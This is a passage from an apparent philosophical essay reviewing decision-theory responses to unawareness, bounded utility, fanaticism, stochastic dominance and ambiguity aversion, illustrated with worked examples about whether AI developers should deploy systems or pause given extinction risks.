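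*A case for ignoring unawareness*, by Toby Crisford, considers a wager that DiGiovanni is wrong. If he is right, we have no good reason to prefer any action, so we lose nothing by making the wager. Crisford finds DiGiovanni's response convincing, which is that other reasons should decide if impartial reasons run out. So only someone who has no other reasons would lose nothing. A company that thinks it wrong to endanger people without their consent would lose something by setting that reason aside in favour of a guess about the far future.

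*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. You may know all the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply. On this model, you can estimate how much you are likely to have missed and keep deliberating until the danger is small enough. This would be an argument for pausing AI development, provided people used the pause to think. The model doesn't cover consequences that depend on facts nobody knows yet, which may include most of what matters about a new kind of AI.

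Acting can supply those facts. In the simulations in *The learning trap*, an agent who did nothing whenever its options were incomparable never acted in 300 runs, so it learned nothing. Exploring and then adapting beat abstaining at every point in a wide credal range, provided the agent had a long time to benefit. But in single decisions without feedback, best guesses did no better than coin flips. Releasing a modest system lets people watch what happens and adapt, whereas launching a superintelligence that might kill everyone is more like a single decision without feedback, because if it did, nobody would be left to use what was learned.

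### Other rules for incomparable options

Elliott Thornley won first prize with *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*. Thornley accepts credal sets but argues that they still rule out some actions. Under standard assumptions, if an action isn't best under any member of the set, some random mixture of other actions has a higher expected value under every member. For example, with the urn of 30 to 70 red balls, tossing a fair coin to choose between the $100 tickets on red and black has an expected payoff of $50 whatever the urn contains, more than the sure $45.

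This refutes the claim that we can never justify a preference, if we can identify such actions in practice. In the comments, a participant conceded that one of the essay's tests for identifying them doesn't rule actions out, and suggested a much harder test instead. The method also can't choose between releasing and pausing if each is best under some member of the set. Clifton adds that being best under one member is weak support for an action, because the same action may look terrible under another. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view, and leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another.

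Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, would replace maximality's yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of justification. One formula in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* divides the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges of expected value by half the sum of the ranges' widths. In the earlier choice between deploying and pausing permanently, a risk of 5% to 20% gave deploying an expected value between −1.2 and 0.45, against 0 for pausing, so deploying scores −0.45, which favours pausing. But if the upper end of the risk range is 12%, the score becomes +0.17, which favours deploying. The recommendation depends on the edge of a credal set, and Clifton worries that such edges are hopelessly fuzzy.

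Another group of replies uses bracketing, which means setting aside the effects we can't assess and deciding based on the rest. The other second-prize essay, by an author writing as Impartial Partially, defends a version in which we judge whether each person would be better off in expectation under one option, ignore everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the remaining verdicts.

This version can violate statewise dominance when we measure outcomes by total welfare. Suppose we know only that the probability of state 1 is between 10% and 90%. The table shows how much better or worse off three people would be under option A than under option B.

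| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | −1 | −1 |
| Bob | +10 | −2 |
| Cat | −2 | +10 |
| Total | +7 | +7 |

Bob's and Cat's expected changes could each be anywhere from −0.8 to +8.8, depending on the probability of state 1. The method therefore leaves both out and counts only Ann, who is certain to lose 1. It recommends B, although A produces 7 more in total whichever state occurs. A rival version uses the largest group whose total we can assess. Here that is all three people, so it recommends A.

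Defenders of the individual version can reply that reasons to help come from particular people, and that only Ann has a clear complaint. DiGiovanni said the essay moved him towards this view, though he finds it more plausible to start from moments in people's lives than from whole lives. Mogensen objects that the answer can depend on how we identify people who don't exist yet. Suppose we give a name to whoever would reach a particular level of welfare under option B. Option A may be certain to be worse for that person, so naming them creates a definite complaint against A that nobody had before.

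DiGiovanni also doubts that bracketing would settle many real choices. Even a donation to prevent malaria seems to help some people in the far future and harm others, and we can't weigh the two groups against each other. Someone deciding whether to deploy AI could count only people now alive, as Bostrom does, but she would still have to judge whether waiting makes a launch safer for them. Her doubts about how a pause might backfire apply to that judgement too.

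## Bounded utility

An outcome that nobody has listed can overturn a dominance verdict because there is no limit to how bad it might be. One response is to use a bounded utility function, which gives no outcome a utility above some ceiling or below some floor. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who wanted bounds for a related reason. Without them, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long, happy life and accept near-certain death for a 1 in 10^100 chance of winning it.

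People who want a limit may want it on utility or on value. With bounded utility, the value of the world has no limit, and ten billion extra happy lives are always twice as good as five billion. The upper and lower limits reflect only the person's attitude to risk. With bounded value, the goodness of the world is itself limited, so each further billion happy lives improves the world by less than the billion before.

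### A limit on utility alone

Stochastic dominance still applies to agents with bounded utility, because the 1969 theorem covers every utility function that rises with the payoff, including one that levels off. The theorem covers these agents more securely than very cautious ones, because a bounded function always has a finite expectation, even against a Cauchy background. A very cautious agent's expected utilities can become infinite against a large-tailed background.

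Take the function u(x) = x/(1 + |x|), which rises from just above −1 for terrible outcomes to just below 1 for wonderful ones. Suppose an agent with this function faces the earlier choice between pausing for good, worth 0, and deploying, which gains 1 or, with probability *q*, loses 10. Success has a utility of 1/2 and disaster one of −10/11, so she deploys if

(1 − *q*) × 1/2 > *q* × 10/11,

which holds when *q* is below about 35.5%, compared with 9.1% for expected value. She accepts so much risk because of the floor, which makes a loss ten times the size of the gain count for less than twice as much.

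If her background is a Laplace distribution with a scale of 100, her threshold has to lie between the two dominance thresholds worked out earlier, 8.6% and 9.6%. It is 9.4% if the background is centred on zero.

| Scale of the background | Highest risk she accepts | Range that dominance allows |
|---|---|---|
| No background | 35.5% | Anything |
| 10 | 12.0% | 5.2% to 14.3% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 8.6% to 9.6% |
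| 1,000 | 9.12% | 9.05% to 9.14% |

Her odd attitude to the gamble came from a sharp bend in her utility function near zero. Once she is uncertain enough about the rest of the world, she can't tell whether the total is near that bend.

She could instead put a hard cap on utility, so that every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives has exactly the same utility. This breaks the rule that better payoffs get higher utility, since she would be indifferent between a trillion such lives and two trillion. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson dismisses such functions because they violate stochastic dominance. Even this cap wouldn't take her outside the range in the table, because outside that range the better option has the higher chance of reaching every level of value, including the levels at which her utility still rises.

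### A limit on value

The theorems add an option's fixed simple payoff to the background value. But if value is bounded because each additional good life adds less, a billion good lives are worth more in an empty universe than in a crowded one. The payoff then depends on the background, so the theorems don't apply as stated.

How serious this is depends on where the levelling off happens. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes two models. The first adds up everything good and bad in the universe and then applies a bounded function to the sum. The theorems still cover this model. Because the bounded function keeps the outcomes in the same order, we can run the test on the sum itself, where payoffs still add, and get the same range of thresholds.

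Russell's other model applies the bounds before adding. One bounded function gives the value of what happens nearby, another gives the value of what happens far away, and the total is their sum. Once a galaxy holds enough happy people, adding more there contributes almost no value, however empty the next galaxy is.

In this model, the far part of the universe has a highest and a lowest possible value, so the background has no tails. Deploying's best possible total is higher than pausing's, and its worst is lower, so neither option dominates at any risk between 0 and 1. If the agent values nearby events by x/(1 + |x|) and maximises expected value, the far part contributes equally to both options and cancels out, so her threshold stays at 35.5% whatever she believes about distant galaxies.

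But she has to say where "nearby" ends. If an AI system could help people settle a thousand galaxies, she could count them as one region with one ceiling or as a thousand regions, each with its own. The second option allows success to be worth up to a thousand times as much. Russell also points out that moving the same people from one region to another could make the world better or worse, even though nobody's life had changed.

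Some theories of value, such as the view that average welfare is what matters, are non-additive without being bounded in either of these ways. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that many such theories come to agree with an additive one when enough people are unaffected by the choice. The average view, for instance, approaches a view on which each extra life counts by how far its welfare exceeds a fixed level. They argue that the real unaffected population may be large enough for this to matter in practice. That would help the dominance theorist with everyday choices, but less with a choice that could decide whether humanity fills many galaxies, because the people affected might then outnumber everyone else.

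### Why ancient Egypt might matter

Philosophers have long objected to the view that average wellbeing is what matters, because it implies that whether a couple should have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. Wilkinson (2022), in *In defence of fanaticism*, raises the same objection to bounded and risk-averse utility functions. The objection rests on a principle called Background Independence, which holds that adding the same known value to every possible outcome should not change which option is better.

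The agent with the function x/(1 + |x|) violates this principle badly. Suppose she knows exactly how much value the rest of the world contains.

| Known value of everything else | Highest risk at which she deploys |
|---|---|
| −100 | 10.0% |
| −10 | 17.4% |
| −1 | 54.5% |
| 0 | 35.5% |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 8.2% |

If archaeologists discovered that life in ancient Egypt had been better than she thought, and her estimate of the total rose from 0 to 10, she would have to cancel a deployment she had approved at a risk of 30%, even though nothing about the AI system had changed.

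Some risk-averse utility functions avoid this. Russell's example is −2^(−x), where a known background multiplies every utility by the same number and so doesn't change the ranking of options. Someone with that function deploys only when the risk is below 0.05%, whatever happened in Egypt. But the function has no lower bound. Russell explains that caution unaffected by known background facts has to continue at every lower level of value, so the utility of disasters can fall without limit.

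Someone who relies on stochastic dominance can press this objection when the facts are known, because adding a known amount to every outcome never creates or destroys dominance. But Wilkinson's second argument, which concerns unknown facts, is a problem for her because her whole method depends on uncertainty about remote places. That argument is set in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know even less.

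Suppose the risk from deploying is 5%, and the agent's background uncertainty, of scale 100, is entirely about how good life was in the Indus Valley. Deploying dominates, so she must deploy. She could instead spend years researching exactly how good life there was, but she already knows that neither option would then dominate, whatever she found. Wilkinson calls it deeply irrational for her to be bound by a requirement that she knows would no longer apply if she learned more.

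This is less bad than it sounds, because a discovery would only make pausing permissible again, not show her that it was better. Still, bounded expected utility avoids the problem. An agent who maximises it has a verdict for each thing she might discover, and her present verdict is the average of them, weighted by probability. Both views let seemingly irrelevant history affect the decision, since her verdict is sensitive to the facts about the Indus Valley and the dominance theorist's is sensitive to her own ignorance of them, so neither is in a strong position to criticise the other for it.

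The bounded agent can also use her critic's defence, which appeals to uncertainty about the rest of the world. The swings in the table of known values arise only if she has no such uncertainty. With a Laplace background of scale 100, her threshold must stay between 8.6% and 9.6% wherever the background is centred. News about Egypt that raises her estimate of the total without changing her uncertainty can therefore move the threshold by at most one percentage point.

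Wilkinson would prefer to remove both kinds of sensitivity. *Egyptology and Fanaticism* proposes that adding independent uncertainty, known or unknown, should never change which option is better. Some background uncertainty makes the option with the higher expected value dominate, so under this principle that option must also be better without the background. A dominance theorist who adopted the principle would have to accept nearly every verdict of expected value, including those about tiny probabilities that she hoped to avoid. To avoid them, she has to accept that her verdicts depend to some extent on remote affairs.

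### The other costs of a limit

*A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2020) gives the fullest account of the consequences of limiting value. If value is bounded and distant galaxies already contain enough happiness, greatly improving the lives of the billion poorest people on Earth would add almost no value. An agent near the limit also becomes absurdly timid. Suppose the value of 10^10 extra years of happy life is very close to the limit, and she must choose between two bets on a fair coin.

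| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller prize | 10^10 happy years | One hour of misery |
| Larger prize | 10^80 happy years | Two hours of misery |

She takes the smaller prize. The extra years have hardly any utility, so a second hour of misery outweighs them.

Near the floor of her utility function, she is too reckless. Suppose she must choose between two bets on a coin toss. In the first, heads makes 10^10 people suffer for a year and tails gives one person one enjoyable day. In the second, heads makes 10^80 people suffer for a year and tails gives one person two enjoyable days. If the suffering of 10^10 people already puts her utility close to the floor, she chooses the second bet for the sake of one more enjoyable day. Beckstead and Thomas consider this worse than the excessive caution, and it is hard to disagree, since few people think that further suffering matters less when there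 is already more of it.

Another of their cases shows that a bounded view can rule out even a small sacrifice for a much larger gain. A machine has a 10% chance of switching on, in which case it saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save ten times as many, but the upgraded machine would have a 1% chance of failing once switched on, and would then save only 999. The engineer repeats the offer, each time multiplying the number saved in a success by ten and reducing the number saved in a failure by one. Each upgrade looks worthwhile, but after a thousand of them the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. With suitable numbers, anyone with a bounded view must rank that machine no higher than the original, and so must refuse at least one of the upgrades.

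These problems arise for bounded value and, with small changes, for bounded utility. Background uncertainty would reduce them only if its spread were large compared with 10^80 lives.

Bradley Monton objected to bounded moral value because one more orphan in need matters just as much as those already counted. Baker (2024) agrees in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, and adds that merely suspecting Monton is right can bring back unlimited stakes. If someone unsure which moral theory is correct weighs the theories by her credence in them, on a common scale of importance, then any credence in an unbounded theory makes the stakes unlimited. She could avoid this by refusing to put the theories on one scale, but then she needs another way to combine them.

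### What a limit buys

The best reply for bounded views is that their rivals can't keep the attractive principles either. Russell proves this with three lotteries, W, X and Y, over numbers of happy lives. In W, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the lottery creates 2 lives if that takes one toss, 4 if it takes two, 8 if it takes three, and so on. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but create one life fewer in each case (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W stochastically dominates both.

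The trick is in how X and Y depend on the coins. They use one extra toss.

- If it lands heads, X creates a single life, and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one.
- If it lands tails, X and Y change places.

However the coins land, X and Y together create exactly twice as many lives as W. W is better than X here and better than Y in a distant galaxy. If what happens far away never affects which local option is better, running W in both places must be better than running X here and Y there. But the two combinations always create the same number of lives.

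So if only the number of happy lives matters, and their value has no upper limit, stochastic dominance is incompatible with the principle that distant events are always irrelevant. The model with separate ceilings on near and distant value can keep both principles, because the value of a lottery like W can't keep doubling. Wilkinson's narrower principle also avoids the contradiction, because it covers only independent uncertainty and Russell's lotteries all depend on the same coins.

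Russell's proof weakens the Egyptology argument, but it does not make bounded views more believable in the case of the 10^80 victims. Russell calls all the consistent positions strange and does not choose between them.

### AI choices with extreme outcomes

The best and worst results of advanced AI could both be close to the limits of a bounded utility function, in which case the ratio between gain and loss would almost stop mattering. An example can show this by changing only the scale of the stakes, with the ratio kept at 1 to 10 and utility again given by x/(1 + |x|) with no background.

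| Gain from success | Loss from disaster | Highest risk she accepts | Highest risk by expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 9.8% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10 | 35.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 49.8% | 9.1% |

Wilkinson objects to this kind of dependence on scale because multiplying every value by the same number leaves the structure of the choice unchanged. For AI, a more practical worry is that two companies with identical evidence could accept very different risks of killing everyone. As the stakes grow, the acceptable risk approaches the distance from today's world to the ceiling, divided by the distance from the floor to the ceiling. This is one half with this function, but it would be one tenth if the floor were nine times as far below us as the ceiling is above us. The companies could disagree about how far away the floor is, and no experiment or safety test bears on that question.

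For someone with bounded utility, a background that is wide compared with the stakes would remove this freedom. When the stakes are 100 and −1,000, a Laplace background of scale 100 is too narrow and still allows any threshold from 0.003% to 63.2%. Someone who caps near and far value separately keeps the freedom however wide the background is.

A limit on utility can also make the agent more willing to accept a short delay. Suppose the earlier delay still halves the risk and gives up 1% of the gain, but success is worth 100 and disaster is worth −1,000. Expected value still favours waiting when the risk is above about 0.18%. The bounded agent, again without a background, waits when it is above 0.01%, because losing one unit of value near her ceiling barely lowers her utility. She would therefore wait to halve a risk of one in five thousand, even though she would accept almost even odds of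 disaster if the alternative were a permanent pause.

Tarsney explains that a person who expects the future to go very well gets little utility from improving it further, so she may prefer a tiny cut in the risk of extinction to a guaranteed benefit. For example, suppose a good future is worth 99, extinction is worth 0, and the chance of extinction is 1%. Someone who maximises expected value would rather add 1 to whatever happens than remove the risk entirely, since removing it is worth only 0.99. An agent with bounded utility prefers the safety work if it cuts the risk by a little over half a percentage point.

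## Fanaticism and very small probabilities

Aumann wanted a limit on utility so that nobody would have to give up a long, happy life for a 1 in 10^100 chance of an enormous prize. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough prize always justifies such a trade. Russell splits the view into two claims.

- Positive fanaticism: for any finite good and any probability above zero, some finite good is so large that having it with that probability is better than having the smaller good for certain.
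- Negative fanaticism: for any finite loss and any probability above zero, some finite loss is so large that risking it with that probability is worse than suffering the smaller loss for certain.

Anyone who maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on value accepts positive fanaticism. They will give up a sure good worth 1 for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize worth more than a trillion. A cautious person can accept it too. If her utility is the square root of value, she will make the same trade when the prize is worth more than 10^24.

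The best-known example comes from Bostrom, who estimated in 2013 that a future civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10^52 human lives. If that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number is 10^50. Bostrom then considered cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent collapse) by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10^−20, which gives an expected gain of 10^30 lives. Tarsney quotes Bostrom's summary that the cut is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is only 10^20 lives, ten billion times fewer than the calculation gives. On either figure, someone who maximises expected value should let a billion people die to make the cut.

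### Humanity's choice and one laboratory's effect

The probabilities in dispute about AI are not tiny. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave median estimates of 5% and 10% for human extinction or something similarly severe. A person who rejects fanaticism completely can still refuse to release a system because it has a 5% chance of killing everyone.

One person's or one laboratory's effect on the risk may be tiny, though. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney compares this to voting. A vote very slightly raises a candidate's middling chance of winning, rather than giving a doomed candidate a tiny chance. Likewise, a safety team might lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9999%. Extinction and survival both have a substantial probability whatever the team does, and only the difference it makes is small.

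Some rules for avoiding fanaticism apply only when the outcomes themselves are improbable. Tail discounting, for example, ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to a total probability of, say, 0.01% at each end. It therefore favors a sure good over a one-in-a-billion chance of a wonderful future. But if extinction has a 50% chance and an action lowers that chance by one in a billion, the change falls in the middle of the distribution, which the rule does not ignore. Tail discounting then gives the same answer as expected value.

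### A line that moves with the background

Tarsney's necessary condition for dominance treats both kinds of case alike. Suppose the choice is between a sure gain of *t* lives and a probability *p* of a prize far larger than the spread of the background. With a Laplace background of scale *b*, the long shot dominates only if

*p* > 1 − e^(−*t*/*b*),

which is roughly *t*/*b*. With Tarsney's figure of a billion lives for the background's middle half, the line for one sure life is at about 1.4 in a billion. Below the line, the sure life doesn't dominate either, because the long shot has the better chance of reaching enormous totals. A person who follows only stochastic dominance may therefore choose either.

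Against such a background, a payoff of 10^52 lives affects the choice in practically the same way as an infinite one. A 10^−30 chance of creating 10^52 lives has an expected value of 10^22 lives, but she may still save the one person instead.

The line depends on what she would give up, so it isn't a rule to ignore small probabilities. A chance too small to justify losing a thousand lives might still justify losing one. She also can't avoid the line by describing one improbable outcome as many even less probable ones, because dominance depends on their combined probability. The line also determines when she must accept Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of an infinite reward outweighs every finite sacrifice. If the chance of the reward is 1% and the background has a scale of 1,000, she must give up any sure gain below about 10 to get it, but she may keep a larger one.

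Suppose a laboratory can spend its budget either on saving 1,000 people for certain or on slightly reducing a 10% risk of extinction, and that survival would lead to 10^52 lives. Expected value favours the safety work if it cuts the risk by more than 10^−49. Dominance requires a much larger cut, the size of which depends on the background.

| Width of the background's middle half | Smallest cut in risk that dominates saving 1,000 people |
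|---|---|
| 1 billion lives | 1 in 800,000 |
| 1 trillion lives | 1 in 800 million |
| 10^20 lives | 1 in 8 × 10^16 |
| 10^30 lives | 1 in 8 × 10^26 |

If the background is a billion lives wide, the laboratory must do the safety work if it would cut the risk by one in 100,000, but may decline if the cut would be one in ten million. If the background is a trillion lives wide, it must do the work in both cases.

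Bostrom's reduction in existential risk gives a 10^−22 chance of 10^52 lives, including the 1% chance that the estimate is right. It stochastically dominates saving a billion people only if the middle half of the background distribution is at least about 10^31 lives wide. Someone who thinks there are many other civilisations, each with a future as large and uncertain as ours, has a far wider background distribution than that. Stochastic dominance then requires her to do almost everything that maximising expected value would, including choosing Bostrom's reduction over saving the billion people.

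Doubt about those civilisations protects her to some extent. Suppose she gives 50% credence to a background a billion lives wide and 50% to one that is vastly wider, with the same centre. The line for one sure life falls only by half, to about 0.7 in a billion, because the narrow half still puts a lot of probability in a small range of totals, where one sure life is relatively likely to make the difference. The line falls in proportion to her credence in the narrow background. At 1% credence, it is a hundredth of its original level, so she may refuse far fewer long shots.

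Tarsney expects some readers to complain that dominance still requires taking too many long shots, such as gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. He replies that the case for dominance is much stronger than our intuitions about such gambles, so if one of them turns out to dominate, we have found a good reason to take it. I think he is right about the principle, but a verdict in favor of such a gamble also relies on a claim about how wide and how independent the decision-maker's background uncertainty is. Someone who finds the verdict incredible can doubt that claim first.

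### From dominance to fanaticism

Tarsney's position would collapse if accepting dominance committed us to fanaticism anyway. Several arguments try to show that it does, given other plausible principles.

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* lists having to turn down attractive trades among the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism. Suppose you can save one person for certain. Someone offers you a 99% chance of saving 1,000 people instead, then 99% of that chance of saving a million, and so on. Each trade looks good, but after about 2,060 of them your chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. If each option is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), the last option must be better than saving one person for certain.

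With a Laplace background a billion lives wide, stochastic dominance requires only the first four trades in the chain, which lead to a 96% chance of saving a trillion people. The fifth trade is optional because the prize is by then so much larger than the background that multiplying it by another thousand barely raises the probability of reaching ordinary levels of total value, while losing a hundredth of the chance of winning lowers it.

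A stronger argument adds a principle about distant events, which Russell calls Simple Separability. Under this principle, if the same thing happens far away whichever option you choose, it doesn't affect which option is better, as long as everything involved has only finitely many possible results. In the example below, you can save one life for certain or take a 40% chance of saving three, and what happens in a distant galaxy depends on the same random event as the gamble.

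| Lives | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Distant galaxy | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sure option plus galaxy | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Long shot plus galaxy | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With the galaxy included, either option can result in a total of one, two or three lives. The long shot has a 70% chance of at least two, compared with 60% for the sure option, and a 40% chance of three, compared with 30%. The long shot therefore stochastically dominates the sure option, and Simple Separability implies that it is also better without the galaxy.

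The same construction works for any probability. For a one-in-a-million chance, we need a million other equally likely states and a prize of 1,000,001 lives. The argument also depends on what Russell calls Compensation, the premise that enough extra good in one place can always make up for a loss in another. Dominance, Simple Separability and Compensation together imply positive fanaticism.

Wilkinson's argument from the Indus Valley is a proof by contradiction that uses different principles. One is Background Independence, on which known background value is irrelevant. Another, which Russell calls Negative Reflection, is that A isn't better than B now if you know you won't consider it better whatever you learn.

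1. Suppose fanaticism is false. Then some long shot is not better than some sure good, even though its expected value is higher.
2. Some independent uncertainty, say about life in the ancient Indus Valley, would make the long shot dominate, and therefore be better.
3. Once you learn exactly how good life there was, Background Independence implies that the long shot is not better, whatever you learned.
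4. By Negative Reflection, it wasn't better before you learned it either, which contradicts step 2.

This argument also needs Compensation, for bad outcomes as well as good ones, because the uncertainty has to extend far in both directions.

### How the principles turn against each other

Russell used the three coin-toss lotteries, W, X and Y, to show that dominance and Compensation contradict full Separability. The fanatic can avoid the contradiction by keeping only Simple Separability, which doesn't apply to those lotteries because they have infinitely many possible results. But Russell asks what could justify the restriction. The principle was motivated by the idea that what happens far away is irrelevant if it is the same either way, and that idea doesn't depend on how many results are possible.

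Wilkinson's argument has a more serious problem, because two of its premises, dominance and Negative Reflection, imply that fanaticism is false. If fanaticism is true, we can design a coin-toss game whose prizes grow so quickly that playing it is better than receiving any one of them. Suppose two such games run independently, and every prize in the second is slightly larger than the matching prize in the first, so that the second dominates. Now suppose you learn which prize the second game gave. Playing the first game is better than receiving that prize, whatever it is. You know this in advance, so Negative Reflection implies that the second game was not better than the first even before you learned the result, which contradicts dominance.

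A milder principle, Positive Reflection, also rules out fanaticism when combined with dominance. It holds that if A is at least as good as B whatever you learn, A is at least as good as B now. In Russell's argument for it, you can commit to taking an option only if fuller information shows it to be at least as good as declining it. That commitment should never be worse than declining the option outright, but without Positive Reflection it can be.

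A fanatic could rely instead on the sure-thing principle, which avoids these infinite games because it applies only when there are finitely many things you might learn. Russell proves that this principle leads to at least one kind of fanaticism when combined with dominance, Background Independence, Compensation in both directions, and Simple Comparability. Simple Comparability holds that a coin flip between a good outcome and a bad one must itself be good, bad or neutral. The cautious utility function −2^(−x) avoids positive fanaticism because it has an upper limit, but it leads to negative fanaticism because it has no lower limit. Given any sure loss and any chance of disaster, however tiny, the risk is worse than the loss if the disaster is bad enough. A company that used this function could never release a system if the possible disaster was bad enough.

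Everyone who accepts dominance therefore has to give up something else.

| Position | Fanaticism | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited expected value | Accepts it | Full Separability and both reflection principles |
| A bounded function of total value | Rejects it | Both forms of Separability, and Background Independence |
| Separate limits on near and far value | Rejects it | Compensation |
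| Buchak's theory, or ignoring small probabilities | Depends on the details | The sure-thing principle and both reflection principles |
| Stochastic dominance alone | Rejects it | Both forms of Separability, Negative Reflection and Simple Comparability |

The last row is Tarsney's position. It gives up many principles, all because it leaves some options unranked. In the galaxy example, the long shot is unranked on its own and better once we include the galaxy. Someone who already thinks that many pairs of options have no ranking can accept this without giving up much, but it will be very hard to accept for anyone who thinks there must always be an answer. Russell calls the position's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted" because it doesn't count the long shot as worse.

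### Why Tarsney doesn't forbid long shots

Rejecting fanaticism completely would mean accepting anti-fanaticism, the view that some sure goods are better than a small enough chance of any outcome, however good. To cover cases like voting and AI safety, anti-fanaticism must also apply to small changes in middling probabilities. On this broader version, some sure improvement is always better than moving a small enough amount of probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is.

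Tarsney shows that this general version leads to circular preferences. To keep the example small, suppose someone always prefers one more year of happy life for certain to a shift of one third in probability. She considers four packages whose results depend on which of three equally likely states is true.

| Years of happy life | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
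| Package B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Package C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Package D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each package after A is the previous one with a year added in every state and four years then taken away in one state, a different one each time. She must therefore prefer B to A, C to B and D to C. But A gives her four years for certain and D only three, so she must also prefer A to D, which makes her preferences circular. A stricter threshold only makes the circle longer. For example, if she ignores shifts of up to one in a million, it takes a million states and a million steps.

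The proof depends on only three premises: every outcome could be better, a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and preferences don't form cycles. Only the last is at all easy to doubt, and Tarsney considers giving it up a serious drawback. The arguments for fanaticism depend on more contentious premises, so he concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked instead of forbidding long shots.

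Someone who leaves some options unranked can still act much like an anti-fanatic without suffering a sure loss. In the example, her only initial preference is for A over D, and she treats each choice she makes as a new preference. She can swap A for B and then B for C. She then refuses to swap C for D, because her earlier choices commit her to ranking C at least as high as A, which she prefers to D.

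This gives an AI company a reason to keep track of the small risks it takes. If each of a thousand releases carried an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. The company may be entitled to accept any one of those risks for a sure benefit, but it can't assess each release in isolation.

### If the future has no expected value

All these comparisons assume that the long shot has an expected value. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that humanity's future may not have one. He starts with the Pasadena game, in which you toss a coin until it lands heads. You win 2 if that takes one toss, lose 2 if it takes two, win 8/3 if it takes three, lose 4 if it takes four, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. Adding the terms in a different order can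 give any total, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson's model of the far future has the same problem. In the model, life spreads into many settlements, and the expansion of the universe carries them so far apart that no disaster can reach them all. Each settlement is at least as likely to found another as to die out, and the average year in a settlement might be good or bad. Extremely large totals of value, positive and negative, are then too likely for an expected value to exist. If we give the model any credence above zero, the future as a whole has no expected value either.

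Tarsney is more doubtful that our descendants could become so numerous. Leaving speculative physics aside, he thinks the heat death of the universe (when no usable energy will be left) and the speed of light put fairly firm limits on how long a civilisation can last and how large it can grow. Wilkinson replies that we don't know that endless growth is impossible. We would have to be certain of the limits, not just confident in them, to avoid his conclusion.

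Stochastic dominance can still rank some options. The Basic Gamble, which either saves two lives or causes one death, can dominate doing nothing even against a Cauchy background, where the total value of the world has no expected value whatever we do. Results are mixed in Wilkinson's test cases, where the stakes themselves have heavy tails.

| What the action changes | What dominance implies |
|---|---|
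| Nothing about the probabilities of different futures | The options are equally good |
| It saves a life now and leaves the far future's prospects as they were | Acting is better |
| It makes future lives likelier to be good than bad, if humanity survives | Acting is better |
| It makes humanity likelier to survive | Neither option is better |

In the last case, survival raises the chances of both a wonderful future and a terrible one, so the cumulative curves cross. Adding background uncertainty doesn't make either option dominant, because the theorems apply only if the stakes have a finite expected value.

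Wilkinson's preferred theory does rank this case. It cuts equally probable slices off the two ends of the distribution, averages the rest, and takes the limit of that average as the slices shrink. If good futures are more likely than bad ones, the theory favours survival. But it then also ranks any increase in the chance of survival, however slight, above any finite benefit to people now alive, which is fanaticism again. A person who follows only stochastic dominance is permitted to refuse that trade. She is also permitted to refuse a safety measure that would make humanity more likely to survive and require no sacrifice from anyone, even if she thinks a good future is far more likely than a bad one.

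## Ambiguity aversion

The dispute over fanaticism takes probabilities as given, however small, but many people also care about how well they know a probability. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options with known probabilities over options with unknown ones. It matters for decisions about AI development because nobody knows the chance that a new AI system will cause a disaster. It also matters because background uncertainty can settle disagreements about risk but mostly fails to settle disagreements about ambiguity.

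### Ninety balls in an urn

Ellsberg (1961) gave the standard example in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls: 30 are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and you choose a bet from each pair.

| | Pays $100 on | Winning balls |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | Red | 30 |
| | Black | 0 to 60 |
| Second pair | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
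| | Black or yellow | 60 |

The most common choices are red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. Someone who prefers red to black seems to think red is more likely. Adding yellow to both bets raises their chances of winning by the same amount, so she should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", but she doesn't. Ellsberg concluded that nobody can infer her probabilities from such choices, even approximately.

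Ellsberg presented the bets to some leading theorists of the day. The economist Paul Samuelson chose as expected utility theory requires. Others, including the statistician Leonard Savage, made the common choices and stood by them on reflection, even though those choices violate Savage's own axioms.

An unusual attitude to risk can't explain the pattern. Every bet pays $100 or nothing, so for anyone with a single probability distribution, the bet in each pair that is more likely to win stochastically dominates the other. Whatever that distribution is, at least one of the common choices is a bet that is no more likely to win than the alternative.

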